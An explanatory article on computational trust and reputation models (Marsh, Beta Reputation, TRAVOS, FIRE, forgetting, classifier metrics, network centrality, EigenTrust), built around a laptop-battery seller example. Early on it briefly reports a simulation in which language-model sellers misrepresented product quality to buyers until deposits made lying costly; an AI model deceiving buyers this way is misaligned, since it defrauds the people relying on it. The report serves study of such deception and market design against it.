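# Computational trust models: learning from interaction data which agents and users are trustworthy

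## What does a computational trust model try to find out?

A computational trust model estimates, from records of past behaviour, whether one party can rely on another. The parties may be platform users, devices on a network, or software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. The model usually outputs a number or a verdict such as "trustworthy", which is used to decide, for example, whether to buy something or hand over a task.

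Suppose a shopper asks a software agent to buy a replacement laptop battery, and two sellers, Arden and Birch, offer the same model at the same price. Arden has 1,900 ratings that average 4.8 out of five. Birch opened three months ago and has three ratings, one of them very bad. The agent has never dealt with either seller. The shopper needs to know which one will send a new battery that matches its description, but can't learn this from the listings.

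Software can already make such purchases. OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*). In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where buyers had the same gap in their knowledge. The language model GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. In each round, a seller privately chose the true quality of its goods and the quality it would advertise. A buyer saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. New ratings appeared after a delay of some rounds. When only reputation restrained them, the sellers misrepresented quality.

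### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

Trustworthiness is how reliably a party does what a given task and context call for, regardless of what anyone believes. Trust is one party's estimate of another's trustworthiness, and it can be wrong. The party making the estimate is the trustor, and the other is the trustee. Reputation is an estimate that pools many parties' reports about one trustee.

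Trust, trustworthiness and reputation can differ, as the battery case shows, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose Arden was honest for four years but last month began sending out refurbished batteries as new. Its reputation is still high because the old ratings far outnumber the new complaints, but its trustworthiness in this task is now low. An agent that relies on the ratings will wrongly have high trust in Arden. Birch sends exactly what it lists, but it has a poor reputation because a customer who ordered the wrong size gave it a bad rating. The same agent will have little trust in Birch, even though its trustworthiness is high.

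Trust can also differ from reputation. A repair shop's agent that has bought from Birch a dozen times without a fault has good reason to ignore the three ratings. An agent that received one of the refurbished batteries last week will distrust Arden despite its 4.8 stars. Jøsang (2007) points out in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that one can trust someone because of a good reputation or despite a bad one. In the second case the trustor has private knowledge, and personal experience typically outweighs what others report.

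Arden's change of conduct is plausible. A seller about to leave a market has little further use for a good reputation, and Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback rose 44% before eBay sellers left.

A computational trust model produces trust by estimating trustworthiness, and much of its evidence is reputation. In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues treat trust as a belief about trustworthiness. They argue that in teams of people and software agents, this belief should match the members' actual trustworthiness. Judging a model by this standard means checking its scores against actual trustworthiness, which is different from asking whether users like the scores or whether the scores agree with each other.

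*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) adopts the view from organisational psychology that trustworthiness combines competence, benevolence (goodwill towards the trustor) and integrity. Interaction records seldom distinguish between these qualities. For example, a buyer who receives a dead battery records the same outcome whether the seller packed it carelessly or knew it was dead.

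### Trust by whom, for what, and when

The statement "Birch is trusted" leaves out most of what matters, including who trusts Birch. Different trustors can read the same evidence differently. Allouah and colleagues gave shopping agents a set of listings that were identical except that one had an average rating 0.1 points higher. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the better-rated listing every time, while GPT-4o failed to pick it in 71.7% of trials. Newer models may do better. Retailers also differ in how they treat the agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), they are split on how far to let shopping agents into their sites, and Amazon blocks outside ones.

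Trust also depends on the task. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) gives the example of someone who trusts their brother to drive them to the airport but certainly not to fly the plane. Similarly, in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, Sandle (2026) reports European research in which shoppers were comfortable with advice from an AI, though most were not ready to let it control their money. For the same reason, trust does not simply pass along a chain of acquaintances. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob to babysit her child and Bob trusts Eric as a car mechanic, but it does not follow that Alice should leave the child with Eric.

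Context can change the decision to rely on something without changing the estimate of how reliable it is. Jøsang imagines a fire drill in which people are asked to climb down from a third-floor window on an old, fraying rope. Most would refuse. In a real fire the same people would use the rope, although they think it no safer. Jøsang calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend on the rope "decision trust". Computational models mostly produce the estimate, and whoever uses it still has to weigh the stakes.

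The economist Oliver Williamson concluded from considerations like these that we should stop using the word "trust" for economic dealings, which reliability, utility and risk already cover, and keep it for personal relationships such as love. Jøsang replies that economic models of risk are abstract and do not explain how to collect the evidence, process it securely and get the results to the people deciding. That seems a fair answer, though it concedes much of Williamson's point, since it treats trust as only an estimate of reliability.

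Trust also changes over time. Song and Barber describe it as building gradually through repeated good dealings, and say it can fall quickly after a deception. Old records go out of date, as Arden's did, so several systems give recent dealings more weight. But age is a crude guide, since a two-year-old sale of a battery may be better evidence about the next battery than last week's sale of a phone case.

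### From Marsh's formula to machine learning

In his thesis, Marsh writes the trust that agent $x$ has in agent $y$ for situation $\alpha$ at time $t$ as $T_x(y,\alpha)^t$. Its values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1, which would mean blind trust, because he held that blind trust involves no consideration of the other party and so is not trust. Zero means neither trust nor distrust, as with a stranger, whereas distrust of someone who has cheated is negative.

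To get a value for the matter in hand, Marsh multiplied three quantities:

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)}$$

Here $U$ is the utility that $x$ expects from the situation, $I$ is how important the situation is to $x$, and the last term is $x$'s estimate of its general trust in $y$, drawn from memories of similar situations. The agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

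$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \widehat{T_x(y)}} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

In Marsh's model, agents with the same history can make different decisions. Suppose an agent remembers three purchases from a seller, with trust values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. A "realist" takes the mean, 0.6. With utility 0.9, importance 0.5, risk 0.5 and competence 0.4, situational trust is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the threshold is 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.25. Trust narrowly exceeds the threshold, so the agent buys. An "optimist" takes the highest value, 0.9, and buys by a wider margin. A "pessimist" takes the lowest, 0.2, which gives situational trust of 0.09 against a threshold of about 0.42, and does not buy.

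The formula has oddities, several of which Marsh listed himself. Two negatives multiply to a positive, so distrust combined with a harmful situation comes out as trust. If competence and trust sum to zero, the threshold is infinite. Importance was meant to represent the agent's own priorities, but it multiplies both sides of the comparison, so any value above zero cancels out. Marsh tested the scheme on simple simulated agents and judged it useful there, but someone still had to supply the utility, importance, risk and competence. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, point out that Marsh assumed utility and importance could be taken directly from the domain.

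Later work relied less on the designer and more on records of past interactions. By the early 2000s, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact, were worried about open networks. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) explains that programs in these networks serve different owners and can join or leave at will. A seller could deliver shoddy goods, leave once paid and rejoin under a new identity. An agent in such a network can learn from its own dealings, ask others about theirs, or reason about the other side's motives. The market's designer can also change the rules so that cheating is no longer profitable. Deception fell when Lei and colleagues tried this in their simulation by letting sellers back a claim with a deposit, which a cheated buyer could win through a successful challenge.

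*Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018) separates trust, which comes from the trustor's own dealings, from reputation, which comes from the reports of witnesses. The systems of the 2000s mostly worked by aggregation. FIRE (2004) averages ratings between −1 and 1. The Beta Reputation System (2002) counts successes and failures and converts the counts into a probability. TRAVOS (2005) gives less weight to a witness whose earlier reports clashed with what the trustor then experienced.

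Averaging works poorly for a seller like Birch, who has almost no record. Machine learning can help because it can use anything measurable about a party and look for patterns that hold across many parties. Song and Barber describe a gradual move over the past decade towards such methods, including classifiers trained on labelled cases, graph neural networks (which learn from the pattern of links between users) and clustering.

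### How a classifier learns and how to score it

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled cases to assign labels to new ones. For example, a marketplace might have records on 1,000 sellers. For each seller it computes features, which are numbers such as the age of the account, the share of orders that arrived late and the count of distinct customers. Each seller also has a label, "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy", which the classifier should learn to predict. The marketplace trains the classifier on the features and labels of 900 sellers, called the training set. It then gives the classifier only the features of the other 100, called the test set, and compares its answers with their labels. If the marketplace tested on the training set instead, a program that had merely memorised the 900 labels would look perfect.

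Say that 20 of the 100 test sellers carry the label "untrustworthy" and the results come out as follows.

| | Classifier answers "untrustworthy" | Classifier answers "trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Label is "untrustworthy" | 12 | 8 |
| Label is "trustworthy" | 3 | 77 |

This is a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the labels, here (12 + 77) / 100, or 89%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "trustworthy" would score 80% without identifying anyone untrustworthy.

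Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time, here the untrustworthy sellers. Precision is the share of sellers flagged by the classifier as untrustworthy who are also labelled untrustworthy, 12 out of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of sellers labelled untrustworthy that the classifier found, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The 8 sellers it missed go on cheating buyers, and the 3 it wrongly flagged lose business they deserved.

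F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 69%. If "trustworthy" is the class of interest instead, the same matrix gives a precision of 91%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 93%. An F1 score therefore means very little without knowing which class it describes.

### Where the labels come from

All four measures compare the classifier's answers with the labels. They measure how well the classifier finds trustworthy sellers only if the labels are ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the model. In research on trust, they often aren't. Researchers can't look up a seller's trustworthiness, so they use one of four substitutes.

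| Source of the label | What it records | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| Declared trust | A user's own statement on a platform that they trust or distrust another user | A shopper marks Arden as trusted |
| Observed outcomes | What happened in particular dealings | The battery was new, or it was not |
| Proxy labels | A measurable quantity that stands in for trustworthiness, which nobody observed | Few of Arden's customers ask for refunds |
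| Cluster-derived labels | The group in which an algorithm placed an unlabelled case, and the name a researcher gave that group | Arden falls among the old, busy accounts, and someone names that group "trustworthy" |

Declared trust records whom people trust, so a classifier that reproduces it perfectly has also learned the mistaken trust of people Arden has fooled. Observed outcomes come closest to trustworthiness, but they exist only for dealings that took place, and they often reach the model as ratings. A buyer who cannot tell a refurbished battery from a new one will give Arden five stars. The refund rate, a proxy label, has the same problem, since buyers who don't notice the difference don't ask for refunds. Cluster-derived labels have a still weaker link to conduct, because the algorithm only groups similar cases and a person decides which groups to call "trustworthy".

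## How does past experience become a trust estimate?

Suppose a shopper's agent has bought from a seller ten times, and eight of the purchases went well. Dividing good purchases by total purchases gives an estimated reliability of 8/10, but the same calculation gives a perfect score to a seller whose only sale went well and no score to a seller with no sales. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids both problems with a standard statistical method that many later trust models have kept.

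### From counts to an estimate

Assume that the seller fulfils each order with a fixed probability $\theta$, which the agent does not know. Before the first purchase, the agent has no reason to favour any value of $\theta$, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

A seller with reliability $\theta$ produces a given sequence of $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes with probability $\theta^r(1-\theta)^s$. Under Bayes' rule, the agent scales its belief in each value of $\theta$ by that probability. Since it started from a flat line, its belief after the purchases has the density

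$$f(\theta)=\frac{\theta^r(1-\theta)^s}{\int_0^1 u^r(1-u)^s\,du}$$

This curve is a beta distribution, with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. Its peak lies at the plain share of good outcomes, $r/(r+s)$. The agent, however, wants the chance that the next purchase goes well, and that is the mean of the curve. For whole numbers, $\int_0^1 u^a(1-u)^b\,du = a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, so the mean is

$$\frac{(r+1)!\,s!\,/\,(r+s+2)!}{r!\,s!\,/\,(r+s+1)!}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

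The agent adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to the record, then takes the share of good ones. Eight good and two bad give 9/12, or 0.75. Eighty good and twenty bad give 81/102, or 0.794, which is closer to 0.8 because the imaginary pair matters less in a longer record. A single good sale gives 2/3, or 0.667, so the seller with one sale no longer scores higher than the seller with ten. A seller with no record gets 0.5.

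### How much evidence lies behind the number

A trust estimate of 0.5 can come from one good outcome in two interactions or a hundred in two hundred, as Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*. An agent should act differently in these two cases, so it needs a second number for how certain the estimate is.

TRAVOS, the model that Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, introduced, gets this number from the same curve. Let $E$ be the estimate and $\varepsilon$ an error that the agent can tolerate. The certainty is the probability that the seller's true reliability lies within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate:

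$$\gamma=\int_{E-\varepsilon}^{E+\varepsilon} f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

| Record | Estimate | Certainty, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 1 good, 0 bad | 0.667 | 0.27 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.750 | 0.58 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.794 | 0.99 |

The last two estimates are close, but the agent has far more reason to believe the second. Conflicting evidence also lowers certainty. Ten good outcomes in a row give a certainty of 0.89, whereas five good and five bad give only 0.51.

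The figures depend on $\varepsilon$, and a more tolerant agent is more certain on the same evidence. Even an empty record scores 0.20, because a band 0.2 wide covers a fifth of the area under a flat curve. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing $\varepsilon$ by measuring how far the curve is from flat. On their scale, an empty record scores 0, a single outcome 0.25, and a hundred outcomes of the same kind 0.99.

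### Asking witnesses, some of whom lie

An agent using TRAVOS sets a minimum certainty and asks other buyers for reports only when its own evidence falls short of it. Each of these witnesses reports how many of its dealings with the seller went well and how many went badly. If the witnesses are truthful and the seller treats all buyers alike, the agent can add their counts to its own. For example, if the agent has made one good purchase and a witness reports eight good and two bad, the combined record is nine good and two bad. This gives a trust estimate of 10/13, or about 0.77, the same as if the agent had made all eleven purchases itself.

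Adding reports together gives the most influence to whoever claims the most dealings, so a liar only has to invent a large number of them to sway the estimate. Teacy and colleagues illustrate this with a belief whose beta parameters are 540 and 280, which give a mean of 0.66. Adding a report with parameters of 200 and 200 lowers the mean to 0.61, while adding one with 5,000 and 5,000 lowers it to 0.51, even though both reports imply a reliability of one half.

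TRAVOS deals with this by checking each witness's earlier reports against how the agent's own later interactions turned out. Suppose a witness says that 80 of its 100 purchases from a seller went well.

1. The agent works out the reliability that the report implies, 0.794. It has divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands, say five, and this report falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8.
2. It looks up the purchases it made after earlier reports from this witness in the same band. Suppose there were ten and seven went well. Seven good and three bad give a beta curve, and the share of that curve inside the band, 0.54, is the witness's accuracy $\rho$. If only one of the ten had gone well, $\rho$ would be below 0.001.
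3. It pulls the report towards the flat curve that represents no information, moving both the mean $E$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\bar{E}=0.5+\rho\,(E-0.5),\qquad \bar{\sigma}=\sigma_{\text{flat}}+\rho\,(\sigma-\sigma_{\text{flat}})$$

With $\rho$ at 0.54, the mean falls from 0.794 to 0.66, and the hundred purchases count as about 4.6 good and 1.9 bad. Even with $\rho$ at 0.95, they would count as only about 60 purchases. A new witness starts with $\rho$ at 0.2, the width of one band, so the agent gives its reports little weight until they prove accurate.

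Jøsang and Ismail had proposed scaling each report by the reporter's own reputation, but a seller can deliver faultlessly and still lie about its competitors. TRAVOS judges a witness's reports separately from its conduct as a seller. The drawback is that the agent must make purchases after hearing from a witness before it can judge that witness. TRAVOS also ignores reports from a witness who always says the opposite of the truth, though they would be very useful to an agent that reversed them.

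Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market of 101 providers, whose true reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Twenty witnesses reported on the providers. Honest witnesses passed on what they had seen, noisy ones added random error, and liars inverted their findings, so that 0.9 became 0.1. A buyer with no purchases of its own estimated every provider's reliability from these reports, and the researchers averaged its errors over 50 runs. Guessing 0.5 for every provider would give an average error of about 0.25. The researchers compared the model with a version of the Beta Reputation System that discards reports far from the majority view.

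When half the witnesses lied, both models were more accurate than the constant guess. TRAVOS's error fell as the buyer gained experience of the witnesses, while the other model's error did not change, because that model does not learn about individual witnesses. When all twenty lied, both models were less accurate than the constant guess, though TRAVOS's error was smaller. The other model was more accurate than TRAVOS, and only slightly, when every witness was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten dealings with each.

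In a further test, the buyers also had some purchases of their own to draw on. When half the witnesses lied and buyers had only ten past dealings with each witness, buyers who listened to witnesses did worse for a time than buyers who relied only on their own experience. This effect disappeared with twenty past dealings per witness. In all these tests, the market met the model's other conditions, with each provider having a fixed reliability and treating every buyer alike. The results are therefore good evidence about dishonest witnesses, but not about providers whose reliability changes.

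### FIRE's four sources of evidence

Witnesses may be hard to find, and an agent that has just joined a market may know nobody to ask. FIRE therefore draws on more kinds of evidence. Its ratings run from −1 to +1, and each is for a named quality such as honesty or punctuality. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes FIRE in full.

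| Source | What it holds | Weight in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | The agent's own ratings of the seller | 2.0 |
| Role-based trust | Rules written by the agent's owner, such as "expect complete honesty from a team-mate" | 2.0 |
| Witness reputation | Ratings from acquaintances, or from others to whom they refer the agent | 1.0 |
| Certified reputation | Signed references that the seller has collected from past buyers and shows on request | 0.5 |

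Huynh and colleagues introduced certified reputation, in which a seller supplies its own references, as a job applicant does. Because a sensible seller will show only its best references, Huynh and colleagues expect these references to make the seller look better than it is, so they give them the lowest weight.

FIRE averages the ratings within each source, giving recent ones more weight. In the experiments, a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. If an agent gave a seller −1 five rounds ago and +1 just now, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and the trust value is (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.33.

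FIRE also attaches a reliability to each value, which serves the same purpose as certainty in TRAVOS. Reliability is the product of two factors. With the experiments' settings, the first is $1-0.5^{W}$, where $W$ is the total weight of the ratings. Here $W$ is 1.5, so the factor is 0.65. The second factor falls as the ratings disagree, and here it is 0.56, which gives a reliability of 0.36. When FIRE averages the four sources, it multiplies each source's weight in the table by its reliability, so a source with little or contradictory evidence has little influence.

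Huynh and colleagues simulated 100 providers, about half of them worth using, and groups of 500 buyers that differed only in how they chose providers. Each dealing brought a buyer between −10 and +10 units of benefit. By the tenth dealing, buyers using FIRE gained 5.5 units on average, compared with 3.6 for those using SPORAS, a central system that pools everyone's ratings. FIRE also used fewer ratings, about 3 per decision after ten rounds, compared with about 16 for SPORAS. FIRE did better because its buyers gave most weight to their own experience, while service in the simulated market got worse with distance, so a rating from a buyer near the provider misled a buyer far away.

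Certified references helped most at the start. By the fifth dealing, buyers with all the tested sources gained 5.0 units, while those without references gained 0.4. That result is somewhat doubtful because every buyer in the simulation gave honest references, an assumption Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic. They left dishonest references to later work, and Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, added a model of each reporter's credibility. The simulation also left out role-based rules, which depend too much on the particular market.

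### Forgetting

TRAVOS gives a purchase from four years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unsafe. The usual remedy is exponential forgetting. Each time a new outcome arrives, the agent multiplies its old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new one.

Jøsang and Ismail showed the effect with a party that behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. If nothing is forgotten, the estimate drops below one half only after 26 bad outcomes. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it takes seven. Forgetting would therefore help an agent that deals often with Arden, the seller from the battery example who began to pass off refurbished goods as new, detect the change much sooner.

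The same quickness can make an agent overreact. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of five successes followed by one failure. The failure lowers the plain beta estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. With a decay factor of 0.5, the estimate falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so one failure cancels out the five successes.

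Forgetting also limits certainty, as ElSalamouny and colleagues prove. The weights of past outcomes add up to $1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots$, where $\lambda$ is the forgetting factor, and this sum never exceeds $1/(1-\lambda)$. With a factor of 0.9 the limit is ten, so an agent that has dealt with a seller ten thousand times can be no more certain about it than ten outcomes at full weight would allow.

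The factor matters, but there is no good general rule for choosing it. One proposal sets it to $1-1/m$, where $m$ is roughly the number of dealings over which behaviour stays steady, but ElSalamouny and colleagues observe that no one explains how to find $m$. They prefer to model the changes in behaviour with a hidden Markov model, in which the seller switches between unseen states, each with its own success rate. For example, a seller might have a reliable state that it leaves once in a hundred dealings and an unreliable state in which 95% of dealings fail. This model fits a seller like Arden well, but the agent must also estimate the states and switching rates, which takes data.

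Wang and colleagues let the agent learn how much to forget. The agent evaluates its own past record as it would a witness's reports, by checking how well it predicts each new batch of outcomes, and gives it less weight when the predictions fail. They tested the method on feedback for five Amazon sellers, with between 60 and 452 ratings each, rescaled from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.34, against 0.35 for the best fixed forgetting factor, which they could identify only by trying them all. It is convenient not to have to tune the factor, but five sellers is a small sample, and an error of 0.34 is more than one star on a five-star scale.

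Some changes in quality are unrelated to how old the experience is. Wang and colleagues simulated a service that alternates between good and bad, like a restaurant with experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch. Every method they tried had an average error of about 0.5, as bad as predicting a coin toss. Recording whether each visit was for lunch or dinner would have solved the problem.

### Where the other assumptions give way

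The beta estimate treats outcomes as independent, like tosses of one biased coin, but real dealings often come in batches. If a seller's last hundred batteries all came from one faulty consignment, they amount to one piece of evidence. The formula still counts them as a hundred, which makes the estimate nearly certain. The same overcounting can happen when two witnesses repeat one buyer's story. Jøsang and Ismail therefore require that each piece of feedback be counted only once, which is hard to check when agents pass on hearsay.

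Some transactions should also count more than others. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through earlier honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail's formula can give large transactions more weight, so that a hundred honest postcard sales are not enough to make someone appear trustworthy when selling an expensive painting.

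The parties must also agree on what "good" means. TRAVOS records only whether the seller fulfilled the contract, so a battery that works but arrives two days late must count as either a success or a failure. Jøsang and Ismail would let the buyer split the outcome, half good and half bad, and FIRE would use separate ratings for punctuality and quality. Witnesses with different standards make the problem worse. If a fussy witness reports 0.5 for sellers that satisfy the buyer nine times in ten, TRAVOS will treat its reports as inaccurate and discount them as it would a liar's, though the buyer could learn a good deal from them by allowing for the fussiness.

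Even when these assumptions hold, a reliable estimate needs a long record. For a seller whose estimate is around 0.8, certainty reaches 0.9 (again with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1) only after a little more than forty dealings, and few shoppers deal with one seller that often. When the record is short, the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. The uniform prior is an odd choice in a market where, say, 95% of sellers are honest, because it rates every newcomer at 0.5.

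An agent also learns only about the sellers it tries. If it always picks the seller with the highest estimate, a seller with no record may never get the chance to build one. In the FIRE experiments, buyers sometimes picked an unknown seller at random, and did so less often as they learned the market. Each trial risks a bad purchase, and what the agent learns may be worth the risk only if it will buy again.

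### From estimates to features

The designer of a trust model of this kind chooses a fixed formula, which sets how much recency or certainty should matter. A classifier can instead learn how much each should matter from labelled cases, using the same quantities as features. Suppose an agent has bought from Arden 24 times, with 20 good purchases followed by 4 bad ones, once from Birch, a newer seller, and never from a third seller.

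| Feature | Arden | Birch | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes, $r$ | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad outcomes, $s$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta estimate | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Certainty, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Estimate with a forgetting factor of 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Arden's plain estimate is the best of the three, and its estimate with forgetting is the worst. A designer who must pick one formula has to choose between them. A classifier that gets both estimates can learn from other sellers' histories that a wide gap between them tends to come before more bad dealings. It can also take features that the beta formula cannot use, such as the value of the order, the number of days since the last purchase, or whether the restaurant visit was a lunch. If the label is the outcome of a purchase, the features must come only from earlier purchases, because later data could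 reveal the label.

The last column shows the limit of this approach. Every stranger has the same row, so a classifier with only these features must give the same answer for all of them, however different they are. A better formula or a better way of forgetting old interactions can't solve this cold-start problem, because there are no interactions to count yet. FIRE can't score a provider that has just joined either, unless a rule about its role applies. SPORAS gives all newcomers the lowest possible score, which stops a cheat from gaining by rejoining under a new name but also punishes honest newcomers.

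To tell strangers apart, the agent needs evidence from outside its own dealings with them. It can use their position in a wider network, as EigenTrust does when it ranks members by the trust that other trusted members place in them. It can also compare them with parties it already knows. *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) takes the second approach with TRAVOS-C, which judges a little-known agent from others that share its characteristics, and relies on the resemblance only as far as such agents have behaved alike.

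## Does a central position in a network show trustworthiness?

A seller unknown to one shopper's agent has usually dealt with someone else. If a marketplace records who has bought from whom, or lets users mark the people they trust, the records form a network in which each user is a node and links run from users to those they trust. An agent can calculate how prominent a seller is in this network without having bought from it. Measures of this prominence are called centrality measures.

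Centrality measures are popular in research on trust. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a paper on helping programmers decide whose Rust code to check before using it, describes centrality as a common stand-in for reputation, trust and influence. Trustworthiness is different from these, and how well centrality tracks it depends on why people made the links.

### Five measures on one small network

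Let $A_{ji}$ be 1 if user $j$ trusts user $i$, and 0 if not, in a network of $n$ users.

| Measure | Formula for user $i$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree | $\sum_j A_{ji}$ | How many users trust $i$ |
| Closeness | $1/\sum_j \ell(j,i)$ | How few steps along trust links the others need to reach $i$ |
| Betweenness | $\sum_{s\neq i\neq t}\sigma_{st}(i)/\sigma_{st}$ | How often $i$ lies on the shortest chain between two other users |
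| Eigenvector centrality | $x_i=\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_j A_{ji}\,x_j$ | How high the scores of the users who trust $i$ are |
| PageRank | $q_i=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_j A_{ji}\,q_j/k_j$ | The same idea, but each user divides their score among the people they trust, and everyone gets a small minimum |

Here $\ell(j,i)$ is the length of the shortest chain of links from $j$ to $i$. There are $\sigma_{st}$ shortest chains from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ of them pass through $i$. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $A$, $k_j$ is the number of users whom $j$ trusts, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Google's founders devised PageRank to rank web pages, using hyperlinks instead of trust links.

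Take five traders. Ana trusts Cleo and Dev. Ben and Eve each trust only Cleo, Cleo trusts only Dev, and Dev trusts only Ana.

Betweenness here is the number of shortest chains that pass through a user. Cleo scores 4, for the chains from Ben or Eve to Dev or Ana. Dev scores 3, for the chains to Ana from Ben, Eve and Cleo. Ana scores 1, for the chain from Dev to Cleo. Ben and Eve score 0 because no chain passes through them.

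For PageRank, everyone starts with the minimum, 0.15/5 = 0.03. Ben and Eve get nothing more, because nobody trusts them. The other three scores depend on one another:

$$q_{\text{Ana}}=0.03+0.85\,q_{\text{Dev}}$$
$$q_{\text{Cleo}}=0.03+0.85\left(\tfrac{1}{2}q_{\text{Ana}}+q_{\text{Ben}}+q_{\text{Eve}}\right)$$
$$q_{\text{Dev}}=0.03+0.85\left(q_{\text{Cleo}}+\tfrac{1}{2}q_{\text{Ana}}\right)$$

Solving these equations gives the last column below.

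| Trader | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Dev | 2 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Cleo ranks first on three measures and third on the other two, behind Ana, whom only one trader trusts. Ana does well because that trader, Dev, has a high score and trusts nobody else. If Dev also began to trust Ben, Ana's PageRank would fall from 0.34 to 0.18 without any change in Ana's behavior.

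Betweenness can give odd results as a measure of trust. Dowtin, Kyei and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Trustworthiness Based on Centrality in a Social Network*, point out that it is zero for everyone in a group whose members are all directly linked, because no one there is needed to connect two others. A group of friends who all trust each other would therefore score the same as a crowd with no links.

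### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted members

The five traders' links record only that one trader trusts another. A network built from past dealings can also record how often each partner delivered well. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) uses such counts to protect file-sharing networks, where members, called "peers", download files directly from each other's computers and some hand out fakes.

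Each peer $i$ subtracts its bad downloads from $j$ from its good ones to get a local score $s_{ij}$. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides by the total:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij},0)}$$

The division gives every peer exactly one unit of trust to hand out, which prevents a dishonest peer from giving its friends a score of a million.

Suppose Ana has had five good dealings with Cleo and one bad one, four good ones with Dev, one good and three bad with Eve, and none with Ben. The local scores are 4, 4, −2 and 0, so Ana's trust goes half to Cleo and half to Dev. Eve and Ben both get zero, although Ana's dealings with Eve were mostly bad and she has never dealt with Ben. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information. They also acknowledge that the shares are only relative, so Cleo and Dev may be equally good or equally mediocre. Keeping the negative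 scores would not be an easy fix, because the calculation treats the shares as probabilities, and the matrix's main eigenvector might no longer consist of real numbers.

The shares fill a matrix $C$, with a row for each peer. The algorithm then computes everyone's global score $t$ by repeating one step until the scores settle:

$$t^{(k+1)}=(1-a)\,C^{T}t^{(k)}+a\,p$$

The term $C^{T}t$ gives each peer the sum of the shares that other peers assign to it, weighted by their current scores. The vector $p$ divides a total weight of 1 among the pre-trusted peers, a few members whom the designers already know to be honest, such as the network's founders. The constant $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of $p$ in the score. If $p$ covered every peer equally, the formula would be PageRank with $d=1-a$.

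Suppose the five traders give out trust as before, with Ben as the only pre-trusted member and $a$ at 0.2. All the trust starts with Ben. After one step, Ben has 0.2 and Cleo 0.8. After two, Ben has 0.2, Cleo 0.16 and Dev 0.64. The scores fluctuate before settling at 0.30 for Dev, 0.26 for Cleo, 0.24 for Ana, 0.20 for Ben and 0 for Eve. If Ana were the pre-trusted member instead, the same dealings would put Ana first with 0.47, ahead of Dev with 0.34, Cleo with 0.19 and Ben with 0.

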